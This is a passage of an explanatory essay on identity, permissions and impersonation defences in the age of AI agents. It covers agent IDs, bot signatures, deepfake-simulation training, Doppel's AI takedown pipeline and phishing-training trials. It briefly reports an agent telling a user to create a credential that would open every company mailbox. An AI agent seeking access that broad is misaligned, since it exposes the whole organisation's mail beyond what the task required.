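By then de la Garza was also calling himself an acting security chief, and he was hopeful about agents. In a16z's *OpenClaw*, he argued that security people have known the right answers for years but users won't put up with them. Getting ordinary people to use two-factor authentication, for example, has been a long struggle. Agents "don't care" how tedious a login is, so companies could give them passwords too hard for people to remember, frequent extra checks and public-key infrastructure, though he joked that his colleagues might throw him out of the room for suggesting the infrastructure. In that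 system, trusted authorities confirm who owns each key.

He is probably right that agents will tolerate the tedium. But a person still has to decide what the agent may do, and can get that decision wrong. Appenzeller spent about seven hours connecting his agent to Gmail. At one point it told him to create a credential that would have opened every mailbox in the company. He understood the request well enough to balk at it, but many users would have followed the instructions. Both men wanted narrower permissions, and de la Garza suggested letting an agent read only emails with a particular label. Until the large services offer such controls, he expected other companies to sell software that sits between the agent and the account and limits the agent's access.

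Websites have the opposite problem, because they need to know whose agent has arrived. Mytton and de la Garza (2025), in *Enabling Agents and Battling Bots on an AI-Centric Web*, discussed how to tell hostile bots from agents shopping for a real customer. David Mytton runs Arcjet, which sells security tools to developers. In a talk for AI Engineer, he described several ways to check an automated visitor, starting with the label that a program attaches to its own requests. The label is easy to fake, an internet address is harder, and a cryptographic signature on each request is harder still. The IETF draft *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (July 2026) describes one such design, in which bots sign their traffic and the signature can be traced to an identity tied to a domain name.

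De la Garza doesn't think checks at sign-up will be enough. In March 2026, he argued that businesses will want AI agents to sign up, so they will have to move their defenses to the places where fraud or abuse would do damage.

Companies face a similar question about their own agents, which de la Garza raised in January 2026 with Ian Livingstone, chief executive of the a16z-backed company Keycard. He brought up the chat tool that had handed one customer's data to another and blamed problems with authentication and authorization, the rules about what a user may do after logging in. Livingstone told a16z that his customers often can't tell an employee from that employee's agent. He proposed giving the agent its own identity and granting it access one task at a time. For example, an investor may have access to hundreds of companies' accounts, but an agent he asks to compare two companies should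 see only those two companies' accounts.

This was Livingstone's design, and de la Garza mostly asked questions and agreed. The basic idea doesn't depend on Keycard. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) also advised companies to give every agent an ID and an owner, and to document its purpose.

An ID of this kind shows which agent made a request, but not whether a stranger talked the agent into making it. That leaves the agent's owner in roughly the same position as Priya's company after the video call. De la Garza again turned to confirmation, telling Livingstone that people will stay involved for the foreseeable future and that an agent booking a vacation in Hawaii should check with its owner before buying the tickets. Livingstone would have the agent ask only when something looked unusual. That would spare people from approving requests all day without reading them, but the software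 would have to recognize unusual requests, which a good social engineer tries to make look routine.

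## Staff training and AI tools that detect impersonation

De la Garza has also backed two kinds of product aimed at the attack that a hardware key can't stop. Adaptive prepares employees like Priya for a convincing fake, and Doppel tries to get the fake removed before she sees it.

### How Adaptive's simulated attacks work

In the April 2025 post on Adaptive, Lackey and colleagues wrote that annual compliance courses and generic phishing tests "simply aren't up to the job". A generic test sends everyone much the same fake email and counts who clicks. They preferred exercises that copy how criminals would attack a particular company, using cloned voices, text messages and emails.

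Adaptive Security's *Deepfake Simulation Exercises* (2026), a guide written to sell the product, describes the most elaborate version. At Priya's company it would go roughly like this:

1. Adaptive gathers recordings of the finance chief from earnings calls, conference talks and LinkedIn videos, and clones his voice and face. He has to consent in writing first.
2. Priya receives an email in his name about an urgent payment. A call in his voice follows, and then perhaps an invitation to a video meeting.
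3. If she questions the call, the software sends another message to confirm the request.
4. The software records how long she takes to become suspicious and to check through another channel, whether she follows the payment rules, and whether she gives in.
5. She gets advice on the spot, and her results shape the training she receives next.

The idea is that just watching a video about deepfakes doesn't give employees practice in refusing a request from their boss. This is plausible but needs testing.

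### How Doppel finds and removes fakes

Doppel works mostly outside the customer's company. Older removal services relied on security and legal staff who reviewed each fake by hand, as Lackey and de la Garza complained in 2024. OpenAI's *Doppel’s AI defense system stops attacks before they spread* (2025), a customer story, gives the sequence that replaced them:

1. Doppel's software takes in millions of domains, web addresses and accounts every day. Simple rules and a small AI model discard the obviously harmless ones.
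2. A larger model, GPT-5, examines what remains several times, each time for a different kind of threat, such as misuse of a brand.
3. A small model that Doppel trained on its own analysts' past decisions combines the answers and labels the item malicious, benign or ambiguous.
4. GPT-5 checks the label and writes out a reason. If the confidence is high enough, the software starts a takedown by itself.
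5. Analysts decide the doubtful cases, and Doppel uses their decisions to train the model further.

Starting a takedown means asking for one. The web host, domain registrar or social network still decides whether to remove the fake, and when.

According to OpenAI, the system cut analysts' workload by 80 percent, tripled the number of threats Doppel could handle and reduced response times from hours to minutes. These are company figures, and they measure Doppel's own work rather than how long a fake stays online.

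a16z also published results from its own trial, in the post announcing its investment. Its security team found Doppel "often 3x faster" on popular social networks. In two weeks, Doppel took down about half as many fakes as the previous service had in a year. That is roughly thirteen times the old rate, but a new service probably begins with a backlog that the old one missed, so the rate may well have fallen afterward.

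SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that Doppel had since launched a product that investigates every incoming email, partly by comparing it with what Doppel already knows about attackers' websites.

### The kill chain

The cyber kill chain divides an attack into stages. The defense company Lockheed Martin adapted it from a military idea in 2011. A defender who breaks any stage stops the attack, and the earlier the stage, the more this limits the damage. Security staff call the moment the attacker first gets in "boom". Prevention comes before it, and containment and recovery come after.

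In the September 2025 essay, Aubakirova and colleagues proposed judging every security product by which stage it interrupts and how much sooner it lets defenders break the attack. They thought this more useful than the industry's product categories, which describe markets. Here is a simplified chain for the phishing campaign against Priya's bank login:

| Stage | What the criminal does | What could stop him |
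|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Finds Priya's name, job and bank | Very little |
| Preparation | Registers bank-example.help and copies the login page | Doppel, if the host acts in time |
| Delivery | Emails her the link | An email filter, or her training |
| Boom | Gets into her account with what she typed | A hardware key |
| Objective | Moves the money | The bank's checks on transfers |

The test shows that Adaptive and Doppel barely compete, although both sell protection against impersonation. It also helps check sales claims, because answering "how much sooner" requires a measurement. The essay did not apply the test to any named product.

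The chain fits the fake video call less well because it describes a break-in, and the criminal on the call doesn't break into anything. He reaches his objective when Priya sends the money, and after that there is hardly anything to contain except the money itself. Almost all the defense has to come before she sends it. Doppel can't watch a private video call, though it might find a lookalike domain that the criminal used to set one up.

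### Why AI might help defenders

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read. Aubakirova and colleagues wrote that a typical team gets thousands a day, and argued that AI could help. It could learn how a company's staff normally communicate and flag a message that doesn't fit. It could also connect weak signals that an analyst might dismiss individually, such as a strange login followed by a request for wider access.

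In the May 2024 podcast excerpts from Lackey and colleagues, Lackey hoped that AI would take some of this work away but said how much was "very much an open question." De la Garza said earlier machine learning had disappointed security teams because companies wouldn't share the data needed to train it. The companies with the most incidents would have had the most useful data, but they also had the most to hide.

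His explanation suggests why Doppel's job suits AI better than most security work does. Fake websites and profiles are public, so Doppel can collect examples without asking customers to reveal embarrassing incidents. Its own analysts supply the correct answers.

De la Garza also bet on open-source models, but to ease a different shortage, the "painful" constraints on the infrastructure needed to run AI. He compared this to the debate between the economist Julian Simon, who expected innovation to overcome scarcity, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who didn't. De la Garza sided with Simon. Open models might ease the data shortage too, though he didn't argue this, because a company can train one on its own machines without sharing its records. Doppel, however, had built its system on OpenAI's commercial models by October 2025.

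### What trials of training have found

The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups. People in the control group who clicked a bad link saw only an error page. People in the other four groups who clicked saw a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise and covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

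On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The effect was statistically significant, but the failure rate depended far more on which email was sent. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password reset, while almost 31 percent clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

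Ho and colleagues also found that people who had just finished the annual security course, which every employee has to take, clicked about as often as people who had taken it more than a year before.

The results support what Lackey and colleagues wrote about annual courses and generic tests, but count against some of their other claims about training. Adaptive's method also includes immediate feedback, which achieved little in this trial, even when the lesson was about the exact email. The trial did not cover cloned voices, text messages or exercises tailored to each employee.

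Adaptive's supporters could reply that employees skipped most of the lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. A phone call in a boss's cloned voice is certainly harder to ignore than a web page. Among people assigned interactive exercises, those who had completed one were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than those who hadn't. The exercises may have helped, or careful people may have been more likely to finish them.

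Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from lectures, with or without interactive exercises, among 12,511 employees of a financial technology company. Only 462 of them were in the untrained group, so chance could shift that group's click rate by two or three percentage points, enough to hide an effect as small as the one in San Diego. More encouragingly, in 36 to 55 percent of the email-and-group combinations they examined, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it, which can protect other employees if the security team acts quickly.

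No independent trial of deepfake simulations seems to exist. The closest evidence measures how vulnerable people are. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones. Overall compliance was 16.5 percent, and up to 36 percent said they would or might help a supposed relative in distress. This was a survey, so nobody lost money or faced pressure from a boss. The results suggest that training has plenty of room to help, but the study did not test whether it does.

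### Detectors outside the laboratory

A deepfake detector examines a recording or image for traces of AI generation. Doppel mainly looks for impersonation, which is in some ways easier to detect, because a fake profile of a company's chief executive is an impersonation even if the photograph is genuine. The weaknesses of deepfake detectors therefore matter most on live calls, where there may be little other evidence.

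Detectors do much worse on real-world material than on laboratory collections. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a test on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) report in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* that, on the same benchmark, the leading commercial detector scored 82 percent and three open-source models scored between 61 and 69 percent. They raised an open model to 81 percent with better tuning, which slightly supports de la Garza's bet. Both forgeries and detectors have changed since 2024.

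*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that routine image compression could significantly lower detectors' performance. Phone calls cause a similar problem for voice detectors. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) explains that a criminal may play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker into a phone. The loudspeaker and the network each distort the voice, but most research collections contain only the clean original.

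Even a very good detector would raise many false alarms, because fakes are rare at work. Suppose a company's staff take 10,000 calls from executives in a year and ten are fake. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both genuine and fake calls would catch nine or ten of the fakes but also flag about 500 genuine calls. That would be tolerable if a flag only prompted someone to phone back, but maddening if it cut off the call.

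### How long fake sites survive

Independent figures on takedowns are discouraging. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after detection. The average was 19.9 days for domains that imitated a particular brand, the kind Doppel's customers worry about. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), which studied scam text messages, found that 83 percent of the domains were still active after ten days.

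A 2020 study cited in *DarkDNS* (2024) found that the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. A service that needs a week to remove a phishing site will therefore usually remove it after the campaign has ended.

This is a good argument for Doppel's emphasis on speed, but it also shows where speed may not help. If Doppel reaches a decision in five minutes and the registrar takes eleven days, the faster decision helps the customer very little. Registrar delays may overstate the danger, because a host can delete a page or a browser can block it while the domain stays registered. A fair test would compare how long fakes remain reachable for Doppel's customers and for similar companies that don't use it. Neither a16z nor OpenAI gave that figure.

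### Noticing a fake or following a procedure

Adaptive's exercises could teach Priya to recognize that the finance chief's voice is fake, or to phone him back no matter how real the voice sounds. Researchers disagree about how well people can learn to recognize fakes, and the results for voices are poor.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real or fake and learned the right answer after each one. Accuracy was 67 percent in the first five rounds and 71 percent among those who had played more than fifteen, and it leveled off after about twenty. Players caught only 61 percent of fakes from commercial voice generators, which are widely available. Compared with players of a similar game in 2021, they recognized fakes about as well but were more likely to mistake real voices for fakes. Telling staff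 to distrust what they hear could make that mistake more common.

In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), practice with feedback raised 110 participants' accuracy on one set of video clips from 63 to 68 percent, but they remained overconfident. Training on still images is more promising, although an employee on a video call can't stop and study a single frame. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel improved people's judgments of images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real pictures.

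The alternative is to assume that nobody can spot a fake and to rely on a procedure, as de la Garza did in 2019 when he advised confirming any request for money. Ho and colleagues also thought that hardware keys and password managers would probably be a better use of money than training. Adaptive Security is close to this position. It calls behavior the most reliable warning sign, such as a caller wanting to skip the normal approvals, and its exercises measure whether staff follow the rules.

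Procedures still depend on people. Scott Currie, UC San Diego Health's security chief, still relies on his staff. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), even a 99.9 percent success rate in blocking potentially malicious emails could let about 15,000 a month reach them. The best reason to rehearse a rule about phoning back is that it fails if an employee drops it when the boss sounds impatient.

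Some evidence suggests that lessons about what to do work better than lessons about what to look for. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a research university. It estimated that clicking on one fake email and seeing the lesson made an employee 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts, could largely remove this effect. Lessons that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. These estimates come from a statistical model of email tests, so they are only weak evidence about phone calls.

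A company could test the training directly by giving it to a random half of its payment staff, calling everyone months later in a cloned voice, and counting how many in each half phone back before paying. Adaptive already records whether employees phone back, so it could run this trial with any customer willing to leave the other half untrained for a while.
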